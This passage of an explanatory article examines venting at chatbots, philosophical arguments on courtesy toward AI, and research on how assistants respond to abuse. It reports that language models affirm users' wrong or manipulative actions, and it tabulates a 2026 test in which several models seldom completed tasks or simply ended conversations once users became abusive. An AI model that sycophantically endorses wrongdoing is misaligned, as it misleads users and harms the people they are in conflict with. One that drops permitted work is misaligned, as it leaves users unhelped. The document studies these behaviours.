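| Group | Anger (15–75) | Aggression (standardised score) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the bag, thought about the critic | 29.8 | 0.21 |
| Hit the bag, thought about fitness | 27.3 | 0.01 |
| Sat quietly | 26.3 | −0.21 |

Students who thought about the critic while hitting the bag were angrier and more aggressive than the control group, who just sat there (d of about 0.3 for both). One man who had thought about the critic got so angry that he punched a hole in the laboratory wall. The fitness group scored in between and did not differ clearly from the control group.

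Later evidence suggests that physical venting is usually useless rather than harmful. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (2024) combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants. Calming activities, such as deep breathing and meditation, reduced anger and aggression by about 0.63 standard deviations. Activities that raise the heart rate, such as hitting a bag or jogging, had almost no effect on average (0.02). Hitting the punching bag may have made things worse for Bushman's first group because they were thinking about the offender.

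Unlike a punching bag, though, a chatbot can reply, and its reply might help. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent about a frustrating experience in two sessions a week apart. According to SMU, the Singapore university where the work took place, participants talked to a chatbot called My AI for ten minutes in one session and typed their thoughts into a Word document in the other. They felt less anger, fear and frustration after using the chatbot than after typing in the document, but there was no clear difference in sadness or stress. They also did not feel more supported by other people or less lonely.

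The relief people get from venting may not depend much on whether they think a human or an AI is listening. Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, randomly assigned 279 people to be told they were venting to an AI or to a human, though a chatbot wrote nearly all the replies. Stress and loneliness fell by similar amounts in both groups. Everyone vented, so some of the improvement might have come from the passage of time.

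In both experiments, people complained to a chatbot about something other than the chatbot. Neither experiment tested whether insulting the chatbot helps or measured how participants treated anyone afterwards. People who feel better after venting won't necessarily behave better. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that players who say violent games calm their aggression are mistaking a better mood for less aggressive feelings. People who swear at Alexa after a bad day could easily make the same mistake.

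The chatbot's reply could also keep the anger going. Gu and colleagues cite research in which eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human respondents did, even when users described manipulating or harming someone. A user who rants about his sister to a chatbot that keeps agreeing with him may spend half an hour thinking about her offences, much as Bushman's first group thought about the critic. A chatbot that helped him calm down or see her side might do some good, but that would be closer to anger management than to venting.

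Who caused the anger may also matter. Bushman describes a 1977 review by Geen and Quanty, who concluded that venting can calm the body only when people direct it at whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation. By that rule, someone who insults a chatbot because of a bad meeting gets no relief, but a customer who swears at the chatbot that has just lost her booking might, since it provoked her and won't retaliate. Even then, Geen and Quanty found that venting did not make people less aggressive, so she may be just as aggressive toward the employee who takes over her call.

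## Should people treat AI as a tool or with courtesy?

Venting at machines probably doesn't make people gentler with each other, but that alone isn't a reason to be polite to chatbots. Some philosophers think people should be polite to them anyway. Others worry more that people will treat machines too much like people. These views conflict less than they seem, because someone can type "please" while believing a chatbot is only a tool.

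### Habits and Kant's argument about animals

The most familiar argument for courtesy has four steps:

1. People often treat conversational agents in ways they would think wrong towards a person.
2. Someone who gets used to treating a humanlike machine callously becomes more callous towards people.
3. People therefore have a reason not to treat such machines callously.
4. Courtesy is a cheap way to avoid doing so.

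The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant made much the same argument about animals. *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* (Sparrow, 2020) explains that Kant thought animals have no moral status because they aren't rational, so nobody can wrong them. He still condemned cruelty to animals, because he thought that people who ignore an animal's suffering are more likely to treat humans badly. The argument relies on the resemblance between animals and people. An injured dog yelps and flinches somewhat as an injured person does, so someone who learns to ignore the dog may find it easier to ignore the person too.

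Kate Darling, whose team asked people to hit toy robots with a mallet, has applied Kant's argument to social robots. In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, she wonders whether a child who grows up kicking a robot dog would find it easier to kick a real one. A man once told her that a colleague kept abusing their company's chatbot for helping new employees, and asked whether this was an issue for human resources. She writes that "we don't know", and that Kant's argument is only good if there is enough evidence for it.

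The second step lacks that evidence. No experiment so far has shown that people who are curt or hostile to an AI become harsher toward other people than those who used no AI. If the behaviour doesn't carry over to people, the argument fails, however unpleasant the behaviour looks. Sparrow advises even people who believe in the effect to look for another argument, because decades of dispute over violent media have left two camps that hardly listen to each other.

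He also points out that roboticists can't easily dismiss carryover, since many of them hope to use robots for teaching. A robot pet can't prepare a child to look after a real one unless something the child learns from it carries over. But a lesson designed for this purpose may carry over much more reliably than a habit nobody meant to teach.

The fourth step isn't quite right either. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 requests a day and spends one extra second on each to be polite will spend about two hours a year on it:

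$$20 \times 365 \times 1\ \text{second} = 7{,}300\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{hours}$$

Spending two hours saying "please" to a chatbot is worthwhile only if it makes the user kinder to people. Avoiding insults takes no extra time, since insults also have to be typed. Kant's argument therefore gives people a better reason to avoid abuse than to say "please".

### Cruelty as a fault of character

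A second argument against abusing AI doesn't depend on whether the abuse affects how people treat each other. It comes from virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that judges actions mainly by the character they express. BBC Science Focus quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that people who spend most of their free time torturing robots are not living well, because this doesn't develop any of the traits that make up human excellence. This claim is modest, since it would also count against spending most of one's free time on slot machines and hardly applies to someone who swears at a chatbot only occasionally.

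Sparrow goes further, arguing that cruelty to a robot can be wrong even if it never affects how the person treats anyone else. He starts with a 2015 video in which a man from Boston Dynamics kicks a robot dog called Spot to show how well it keeps its balance. Many viewers commented that they felt sorry for the robot or that the kick was cruel. Sparrow then imagines a man who owns two robot butlers, one white and one black. The man is always considerate to the white one but swears at and beats the black one. Neither robot feels anything and both belong to him, yet Sparrow expects many people to find his behaviour racist and wrong.

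He argues that "viciousness towards robots is real viciousness" because vices consist of what people feel and fantasise about as well as what they do. Only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is itself a fault.

This argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The man who kicked Spot was demonstrating a product, and nothing suggests that he enjoyed the thought of hurting a dog. A caller who swears at a phone menu is usually frustrated, and the swearing may show impatience but not cruelty. The argument also gives no reason to object to the plain commands that make up most chatbot use.

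Sparrow also accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is itself unethical. Many people will reject this consequence of his argument, which seems to condemn a good deal of ordinary gaming. A player who runs over pedestrians in *Grand Theft Auto* might reply that he enjoys the absurdity and the driving, not the suffering. Whether Sparrow's argument applies to someone who taunts a chatbot also depends on what the person enjoys.

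Boyd (2025), in *Is It Okay to Be Mean to AI?*, defends some hostility toward AI. After the fast-food chain Taco Bell replaced some drive-through workers with chatbots, one customer ordered 18,000 cups of water and temporarily crashed the system. Boyd suggests that this may have been righteous indignation more than cruelty, because chatbots make many people's lives harder and have no moral status. He also thinks that yelling at a broken office printer is both justified and cathartic, though research on venting gives little support to the claim about catharsis. His point about indignation is stronger, since anger at being forced to use a bad product can be reasonable. But the company deserves that anger, and a prank order may cause trouble for the remaining employees.

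### Is kindness to a robot a virtue?

Sparrow thinks cruelty to robots deserves blame, but he doesn't think kindness to them deserves praise. He imagines someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and speaks to it gently, and he sees nothing admirable in this.

People judge failed attempts at harm and failed attempts at help differently. They consider a bungled murder attempt nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help much less admirable than real help. Someone who is cruel to a robot still expresses cruelty even though the robot is never hurt, whereas treating a robot kindly is harder to call kindness because the robot never benefits.

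The other reason is that virtue requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good in life and how to achieve it in the world as it is. A wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness, but cruelty doesn't require any such understanding. Sparrow allows that someone who winces when a robot dog gets kicked may be showing concern for real dogs, and that someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal may be showing real kindness.

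*Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) disputes the asymmetry. According to *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026), one of Coeckelbergh's objections is that vice also needs practical wisdom, since deliberately harming a robot requires knowing its weak points. That seems to show only that effective cruelty takes skill, whereas Sparrow claims that even a clumsy attacker is cruel.

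Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people share Sparrow's intuition. Each of 146 Americans read four short stories about how someone treated a robot, then rated that person's courage, justice, prudence and temperance from 1 to 10. The behaviour in the stories had ten levels, from least to most morally acceptable, and each participant saw only one level. The ratings averaged about 3.1 at the bottom level and 7.9 at the top. Both averages are about 2.4 points from the middle of the scale, so people praised good treatment about as strongly as they condemned bad treatment.

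Those averages are rough because there were only about 15 people at each level. They also don't refute Sparrow, who is mainly arguing about what people ought to praise. He accepts that kindness to a robot is some evidence of a kind disposition, and the participants may have been responding to that evidence, since they were rating the person's character.

If Sparrow is right, the virtue argument is a reason not to enjoy abusing a chatbot, but thanking one isn't virtuous. The argument from habit could still support saying thank you. Sparrow himself says that if kindness to robots made people kinder to creatures that can benefit from kindness, there would be a case for encouraging it, even though kindness to robots isn't real kindness.

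### The case for tool framing

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, gives the best-known argument for treating AI as a tool. She uses "robot" broadly enough to include a digital assistant that listens and talks. She explains in the chapter that she doesn't mean robots should be people whom others own. She means that they should be "servants you own". Her argument rests on four claims:

- Having servants is good and useful, provided no one is dehumanised.
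- A robot can be a servant without being a person.
- It is right for people to own robots.
- It would be wrong to let people think that their robots are persons.

Her main worry is that people who see a machine as a person will give it what they owe to other people. People have only so much time and attention for relationships, and she thinks radio, television and computer games already use up some of it. A robot companion could use up more, because dealing with it is less risky than dealing with a human. For example, someone who does something stupid in front of a robot can delete its memory of it.

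Personifying machines can also hide who is responsible. If an army says that a robot decided to shoot, the commanders who sent it may escape blame. Bryson gives a more ordinary example, in which a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning and nobody is there to apologise or call a taxi for passengers with a flight to catch. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues make her concern more plausible, since people blamed an AI less than a human for the same unfair decision. That reduces the total blame unless people shift the difference to whoever chose to use the AI.

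She adds that calling something human when it isn't devalues real humanity. This is close to assimilation, for which there is some short-term evidence.

Much of Bryson's case, like the argument from habit, depends on facts that researchers haven't established. The studies that followed Replika and ChatGPT users for weeks didn't settle whether chatbots draw people away from each other. Bryson accepts that a machine's companionship might help some isolated people, as dogs do.

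Her argument also applies more to companion apps than to manners, because thanking a chatbot takes almost no time away from anyone. She isn't trying to stop people from naming or petting their robots. She compares this to talking to plants, which she says does no harm as long as the people who do it and those around them know that plants don't understand. Most of the duties she describes fall on builders, who should make robots that nobody owes anything to. For example, they should back up a robot's memory elsewhere, so that nobody hesitates between saving the robot and saving a human from a burning building.

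Suleyman is also mainly concerned with what companies build. In his 2025 essay, he warns that developers could soon combine fluent language, a long memory, apparent desires and claims of experience into an AI that seems conscious but isn't. He expects some users to campaign for its rights, which would divide society and draw concern away from people and animals. He wants AI to have "personality without personhood", including deliberate moments that break the illusion of consciousness. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he adds that AI must not "trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer.

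In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) calls current AI systems "internally hollow" and says that an AI trained to think it might have rights could be impossible to control. He criticises Anthropic for training Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and argues that Claude is only repeating its training when it expresses that uncertainty. *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Suleyman clarified two months later that he would change his mind if evidence of consciousness emerged, though he thinks building conscious AI "would be reckless".

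Suleyman is right that a model's trained statements are poor evidence that it has feelings. The same objection applies to denials, because a model trained to say it feels nothing would say so whether or not this was true. He therefore needs other grounds for his confidence that AI isn't conscious, and he relies partly on the theory that only living things can be conscious, though he grants that the science isn't settled.

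His proposal could appeal even to people who accept Kant's argument. If a machine never seems to suffer, people who are brusque with it aren't practising indifference to suffering, though they would still get practice at giving orders in ordinary language.

### Practising the role of master

One objection to Bryson's view that robots should be servants is that an owner gets used to commanding something that talks, obeys and never expects anything in return. Even if the robot isn't a person, its owner could learn to enjoy being a master.

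Bryson's account of what is wrong with human servitude suggests a reply. She says human servants have their own goals, which they deserve to be able to pursue. A robot has only the goals that people give it, so its owner isn't overriding anyone's goals. Using a dishwasher doesn't make anyone a tyrant, though the comparison is weaker for an AI that people talk to in the words they would use with a colleague.

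Her use of the word "slave" makes the objection harder to answer. She acknowledges that the African slave trade linked slavery with racism and endemic cruelty, and that people in power are cruellest when they dehumanise those below them. Calling robots slaves invites owners to imagine themselves in that position of power, however she defines the word. For people who dislike the idea of having any servant, she suggests thinking of the robot as an extension of the user's own mind, somewhat like a notebook. That comparison still treats the robot as a tool without making the user a master.

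The objection is most convincing when a machine resembles people who have been treated as servants. The owner of Sparrow's black robot butler is re-enacting the history of black people being treated this way. The concern about assistants with female voices is similar, and a company can avoid it by choosing a different voice.

People can still practice domination on an AI that is presented as a companion. Bryson suspects that some people want a robot friend because it will never argue and they can boss it around. A man who calls an AI his girlfriend and resets it whenever it disagrees with him may be getting more practice at domination than a man who dictates letters to one.

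The disagreement would be much more serious if an AI were a person. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to designing such beings to serve, even if they are content, because this would create a master race and a race of "self-abnegating slaves". Bryson would not build them either, because she thinks it is wrong to make robots to which people would have the same obligations as to a person.

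For today's systems, the objection is a version of norm leakage and has the same gap in its evidence.

### What witnesses conclude

People also have a more selfish reason to behave well towards a bot, since others may be watching. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a game played for real money. A Helper decides whether to split some money equally with a Beneficiary, who has none. A Punisher sees the decision and can pay to take away half the money of a Helper who kept everything. A Trustor then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return.

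The Beneficiary was sometimes a human and sometimes a bot. The table compares the two cases when the other players were human. Trust is the average share of their money that Trustors sent.

| | Human Beneficiary | Bot Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Trust in Helpers who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in Helpers who kept everything | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a Helper for keeping everything | 48% | 27% |
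| Extra trust that Punishers gained by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

People who shared with a bot earned about as much trust as people who shared with a human, and the small gap could be due to chance. Those who gave a bot nothing lost a lot of trust, though less than those who gave a human nothing. Overall, sharing raised trust by 36 points when the recipient was a bot and by 54 when it was a human. Observers therefore judged people's character by how they treated a bot, though only about two-thirds as strongly as by how they treated a human.

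Participants were much less willing to enforce good treatment of bots than of humans. Few paid to punish a Helper who had shared nothing with a bot, and those who did gained almost no extra trust. When explaining their decisions, 47 percent of participants mentioned moral or other principles if everyone was human, compared with 21 percent if the Beneficiary was a bot.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about manners, because refusing money to a bot is different from insulting it. But the argument from witnesses has an advantage over Kant's, because it works even if rudeness to bots doesn't cause rudeness to people, as long as the same people tend to do both. Rudeness to a bot would then be a warning sign, as cruelty to animals is.

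Abusing a chatbot is a weak sign that any one person also mistreats people. In the invented example from earlier, only about 18 percent of the people who abused chatbots also abused colleagues. At that rate, a manager who learned that an employee insulted the company chatbot would have some reason to be wary of him, but she would probably be wrong to assume that he also mistreated his colleagues. If everyone were polite to chatbots for the sake of appearances, witnesses would learn less about a person from that politeness.

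Makovi and colleagues also found that, under certain conditions, telling Trustors that most participants thought Helpers should share tended to make them treat bots and humans more similarly. People may judge rudeness to AI more harshly if they believe that others disapprove of it.

*The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues, 2024) is a smaller study of rudeness. Twenty-four students at a Swedish university each sat in a mock café while a researcher, playing another customer, ordered from a humanoid robot waiter. Each student saw four scenes, one for each combination of polite or rude customer and polite or rude robot. The rude customer told the robot, "From you I don't expect decent coffee," and the rude robot asked the customer whether he was blind.

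The students generally disliked the rude robot, but often found its behaviour fairer and more justifiable when the customer had been rude to it. They apparently held the customer partly responsible, as they might have if the waiter had been human. But Kaptelinin and colleagues asked them to judge only the robot, so the study doesn't show how much respect a rude customer loses. The students were also taking a course in human-robot interaction, so they may have thought more about robots' social behaviour than most café customers.

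### Feelings that fit the machine

The arguments so far mostly assume that current AI has no moral status, meaning that it doesn't matter morally for its own sake. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose a rule for designers that doesn't depend on this assumption: an AI should prompt emotional reactions that fit its real capacities and moral status.

Designers can break the rule by making users care too much, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo call overshooting. They imagine a parent who spends money on luxury features for a chatbot companion when a child needs emergency dental care. Undershooting means making users care too little. Suppose a company built an AI with the inner life of an adult human and gave it only a plain text interface. The system longs to live, but all it can display is "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N".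 Even users who knew it was a person might delete it without much thought.

A third mistake is to design an AI that prompts the wrong kind of feeling in users. If an AI could suffer, a company might train it to seem delighted to work every hour of the week, so that users never felt they should let it rest.

If current chatbots have no moral status, the rule supports much of what Bryson and Suleyman want. A customer service bot shouldn't plead or sound hurt. If it does, a label isn't enough to fix the problem, because a user can believe a notice that reads "I am not sentient" and still feel sorry for the bot. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also raise a version of Kant's worry as a question for research. Users who know that the machine feels nothing may have to keep suppressing their sympathy for it, which could dull their sympathy for people and animals. They exempt fiction and role-play from the rule,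 as long as people's ordinary attitudes return afterwards.

The rule is hard to apply when nobody knows the AI's moral status. Suppose experts think there is a 10 percent chance that a system can suffer as much as a dog. Designers could make it just expressive enough to get a tenth of the sympathy a dog would get. But users would then be certain to have the wrong reaction, because that is far too little sympathy if the system does suffer, and any sympathy is too much if it doesn't.

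Schwitzgebel and Sebo say that designers should try to leave users uncertain whether the system matters, rather than confident that it matters a little. When someone asks a language model whether it has feelings, for example, it could explain why experts disagree. Uncertainty is easier to convey with words than with a face or a voice, which prompt feelings before the user has thought about probabilities. The same design also affects people differently, since some users fall in love with companion apps that others find repulsive.

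Designers could also correct for errors they expect users to make. If people reliably see too much humanity in a certain kind of chatbot, the company can make it a bit plainer than its real status would justify. Schwitzgebel and Sebo find it harder to justify making a system seem less important than it is to prevent dangerous sympathy for it, since that is arguably deception.

Schwitzgebel has a second rule that would avoid the difficulty. Under this rule, quoted in *AI systems must not confuse users*, developers should not create AI whose moral standing is unclear. They should build either obvious artefacts or beings that clearly deserve moral consideration. But developers would first have to agree on which systems are unclear, and they already disagree about Claude. Suleyman thinks it is plainly an artefact, while Anthropic says it isn't sure.

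## How should a model answer abuse?

An assistant's designers have to decide how it responds to insults, whatever its moral status. For years, Apple's voice assistant Siri replied, "I'd blush if I could," when a user called it a bitch. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used that line as the title of a 2019 report on women and digital skills, in which it argued that such replies do harm outside the conversation.

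### The charge against Siri and Alexa

Apple had already replaced Siri's reply to gendered abuse, "I'd blush if I could", when UNESCO and the EQUALS coalition published the report named after it. According to EQUALS's summary of the report, *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), Siri now replied "I don't know how to respond to that", but was still as submissive under such abuse as when it launched in 2011. In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, UNESCO's director of gender equality, Saniye Gülser Corat, says that the assistants' "hardwired subservience influences how people speak to female voices" and also sets a model for how women respond to requests.

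UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage gendered insults. The Week's *How smart speaker AIs such as Alexa and Siri reinforce gender bias* lists two of the replies UNESCO suggested, "no" and "that is not appropriate".

Some companies did make changes, which Lima and Morisseau describe. Amazon added a statement to Alexa's guidelines that the assistant has no gender, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default. In 2022 the beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer sexist insults with insults of their own. In 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released an add-on that makes Alexa explain why a comment is sexist and give figures on the harm that verbal abuse does to women.

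No published experiment seems to have tested whether men who harass a submissive assistant treat women worse afterwards. In the closest study (Winkle and colleagues, 2021, cited in Lima and Morisseau), robots that responded to abuse in a feminist way seemed more credible to girls and reduced gender bias in boys. This is encouraging, but less biased boys won't necessarily treat girls better, and the result concerns the benefits of an assertive robot more than the harm of a submissive one.

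Lima and Morisseau think the harm depends partly on who is listening. If a man insults Alexa when he is alone, nobody else can pick up a norm from him. If his friends or children hear him, they may take the insults to be about women and decide that such talk is normal or funny. One study they cite found that sexist jokes made men with hostile attitudes towards women more willing to defend existing gender inequality. If Lima and Morisseau are right, a smart speaker in a shared kitchen is a bigger concern than a chatbot on somebody's phone.

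*Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes spillover into offline behaviour as a risk to take seriously. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments for high-risk systems, but most assistants aren't in that category.

### Which replies people approve of

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked people which replies to abuse were appropriate. They searched 600,000 customer conversations for abuse, most of it sexual, and condensed it into 109 typical remarks. They then sent these remarks to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and other chatbots, and collected 2,441 replies. A group of 472 crowd workers rated how acceptable the replies would be in a workplace. These are the average ratings for the main types of reply, on a scale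 from 0 to 1.

| Reply | Sample line | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing politely | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer." | 0.48 |
| Ignoring | No reply | 0.45 |
| Joking | "Dirt, grime" (after "Talk dirty to me") | 0.43 |
| Scolding | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings." | 0.42 |
| Deflecting | "We were discussing you, not me." | 0.41 |
| Flirting | "In the cloud, no one knows what you're wearing." | 0.34 |
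| Retaliating | An order to go away, followed by a slur | 0.34 |

Raters clearly preferred polite refusal to retaliation, by about 0.7 standard deviations, but preferred it to scolding by only about 0.3. The order also changed with the remark and the rater. Scolding ranked third after sexual insults but eighth after questions about the assistant's gender or sexuality. Raters aged 45 and over gave joking replies a score of 0.31, while every younger group gave them at least 0.43. Men and women hardly differed, though the comparisons by age and gender included only 190 raters.

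Companies rarely used the reply that people liked best, a polite refusal. Cortana gave one 17 percent of the time and Alexa 2 percent. Removing abusive words from the training data didn't solve the problem. One experimental model was trained on Reddit messages filtered this way, yet 44 percent of its replies came across as flirtatious. When a user mentioned enjoying porn, it replied, "Please tell me more about that!" Perhaps its training data included too few examples of people objecting.

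Unlike these raters, who were onlookers, the participants in a 2020 experiment by Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Molefi and Mun Yong Yi delivered the abuse themselves. Each participant abused three agents in turn, by text or voice: one that avoided the subject, one that showed empathy and one that retaliated. Participants felt less angry and more guilty after dealing with the empathetic agent, and thought it was the most capable. They rated the avoiding agent as the least appropriate and least competent, and had mixed views of the one that retaliated.

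The researchers measured guilt and shame because other studies suggest these emotions make people less aggressive. But people told to insult a bot may feel guilty for different reasons from people who choose to. Cercas Curry and Rieser had raised this objection to an earlier version of the experiment. Guilt during an experiment also isn't evidence that anyone behaved better afterward.

### Which replies stop the abuse

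*Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (Li, Soylu and Manning, 2021) examines 13,276 conversations from 2020 in which Alexa users chose to say something offensive to a bot. The bot picked one type of reply for each conversation, and the researchers checked whether the user offended again.

| Reply | Sample line | Conversations with another offence |
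|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Avoiding | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Avoiding and changing the subject | The same line, then "So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Naming the offence and changing the subject | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then the question | 47% |
| Empathising and changing the subject | "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't", then the question | 43% |

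Changing the subject made by far the biggest difference. "I'd rather not talk about that" leaves a user with little to say except more abuse, and nearly everyone who got only this reply either offended again at once or left. A question about music gives the user something else to answer. Users who offended again after a change of subject took about seven turns to do so.

Empathy may have worked slightly better than avoidance, but the difference of about 3 points could be chance, since Li and colleagues made several comparisons. The figure for asking why may be too high, because the software counted any message that contained an offensive phrase, and someone who honestly explains an offensive remark may have to repeat it. But the researchers also read the answers and concluded that the question mostly invited more abuse.

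For UNESCO's purposes, the most useful comparison is between replies that avoid the offence and replies that name it. When the bot also changed the subject, users offended again equally often after either kind of reply, and a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely. A company can therefore have its assistant object to harassment without provoking more of it, at least if the objection is as mild as this one. Li and colleagues worry about bots that never object, because more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual, Alexa had a female voice by default, and users might conclude that such remarks would go unnoticed in real life too.

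The experiment measured only abuse of the bot within a single conversation, so it doesn't show whether a user who switches to talking about music is any less likely to harass a waitress that evening.

### What language models do now

Unlike those scripted bots, a language model writes its own reply and usually has a task to finish. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in July 2026. Every conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code or a plan, and a scripted user then became more abusive over five messages. Three other AI models classified the replies. The table covers the last reply in 48 conversations per model.

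| Model | Objected to the user's tone | Offered further help | Did some work on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 100% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 83% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 75% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 100% | 17% |
| Qwen3 Max | 38% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 44% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15% | 52% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 31% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 usually objected to the user's tone and kept helping, so a model can do both. The two Claude models always offered to keep helping but seldom did so in the same reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the user's tone, and half the time it only said it was ending the conversation.

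The models that did little work may look less helpful than they were, because the judges saw only the user's last message and the reply, and couldn't check how either related to the earlier conversation. Providers also change their models often, so the results may not apply to newer versions. More importantly, Guey and colleagues didn't study real users, so they can't say which of these replies calms anyone down.

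### The case against rebukes

Lima and Morisseau doubt that making assistants more assertive is worth the effort. They argue that nobody knows how common abuse is, because companies keep their customers' conversations private. More is known now, because Shao and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues have counted abuse in large sets of chatbot logs. Cercas Curry and Rieser had also found abuse in about 5 percent of the customer conversations they searched. But these counts suggest that only a small share of conversations are abusive.

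Some of the abuse may also be play. Amateur developers have published free add-ons that make Alexa belch or insult its owner, and people install them for fun. Someone who enjoys these insults may tease Alexa back without contempt for women.

Lima and Morisseau, whose doubts about spillover still apply, also question whether a rebuke teaches anything. People who feel that someone is trying to control them sometimes assert their freedom by doing the opposite, which psychologists call reactance. In a study of 1,486 Chinese students, both men and women found overtly positive portrayals of women patronising and reacted badly to them.

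The Alexa experiment is a closer test than that study, which wasn't about chatbots. Users offended no more often after the bot named the offence than after it politely avoided the subject, which suggests that not every objection causes reactance. However, "That is a very suggestive thing to say" takes only a few seconds. A lecture, like the statistics that ActionAid's version of Alexa recites, could still backfire.

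Lima and Morisseau also object that campaigns like ActionAid's treat insulting Alexa as similar to harassing a woman, which can make the real harassment seem less serious. In 2019 the computer-generated influencer Miquela appeared in a video about a sexual assault "she" had experienced, and many people found it exploitative. Lima and Morisseau also suspect that an assertive assistant is an easy way for a company to look good. In a 2023 Fawcett Society survey, 72 percent of women in technology jobs said they had experienced sexism at work, which a new script for Alexa does not address.

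They themselves prefer neutral replies such as "This could be misinterpreted". They argue that because an AI has no personal opinions, users are less likely to feel that it is trying to win. But they also argue that an assistant's replies reveal what its makers find acceptable, and users can work that out too. The suggested reply is also a strange response to someone calling Siri a bitch, because that insult is hard to misinterpret. Their advice that companies be open about trying to improve people's behaviour is easier to accept.

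### When the model takes the user's side

The best evidence that a model's reply can affect how people treat each other comes from research in which nobody insulted the model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask AI about their personal conflicts. They found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

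Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had set the AI either to affirm what users had done or not to.

People who got the affirming replies were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Their willingness was 28 and 21 percent lower in the imagined disputes and 10 percent lower in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined disputes and 25 percent in the real ones. The 10 percent drop is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it followed a single conversation about a real conflict.

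A warm, humanlike style had no clear effect on these results compared with a neutral, machinelike one. It also didn't matter whether participants thought the reply came from an AI or a person. The harm therefore came from what the model agreed with, so a company couldn't remove it by making the model sound colder. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the harm arose partly because the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

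The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so nobody knows how many apologised. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers told the comparison group's AI to be critical of the user but polite. Criticism may therefore have made people more willing to apologise, and agreement may have changed nothing.

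That question matters less for a company choosing between the two kinds of model. In the live chats, the affirming AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, and people who talked to the more critical AI were more willing to make amends. But users trusted the affirming AI more and rated its replies about 9 percent higher, which gives companies little reason to switch.

### Five proposals for a firmer model

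Gu and colleagues, who proposed norm leakage, want developers to train models that support considerate habits. Such a model would have five features:

- It stays neutral and doesn't act like a servant, even when users give blunt commands.
- It answers demeaning messages calmly and firmly instead of silently complying.
- It tells users when a request is uncivil.
- It is respectful without flattering users or agreeing with them for no good reason.
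- It makes clear that it is a machine, especially when it shows emotional skills or hands a user over to a person.

The advice against unwarranted agreement has the most support, though only from what people said they intended to do. The evidence for firm replies and explicit objections is the Alexa experiment, which measured later abuse of the bot. In the Lisa experiment, customers wrote more fully to a chatbot once they knew a human might be reading, which suggests that a clear boundary between people and machines may be useful. None of this research measured how users then treated a person.

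Nobody seems to have tested whether a less servile answer to blunt commands changes users' habits. It would be worth testing, because bluntness is much more common than abuse, so changing how models respond to it would affect far more people than changing how they respond to insults.

Gu and colleagues accept that these features might help, make things worse or have unintended effects. They suggest giving some users a model tuned to be as deferential as possible and others a less subservient one, then tracking how both groups behave towards people.

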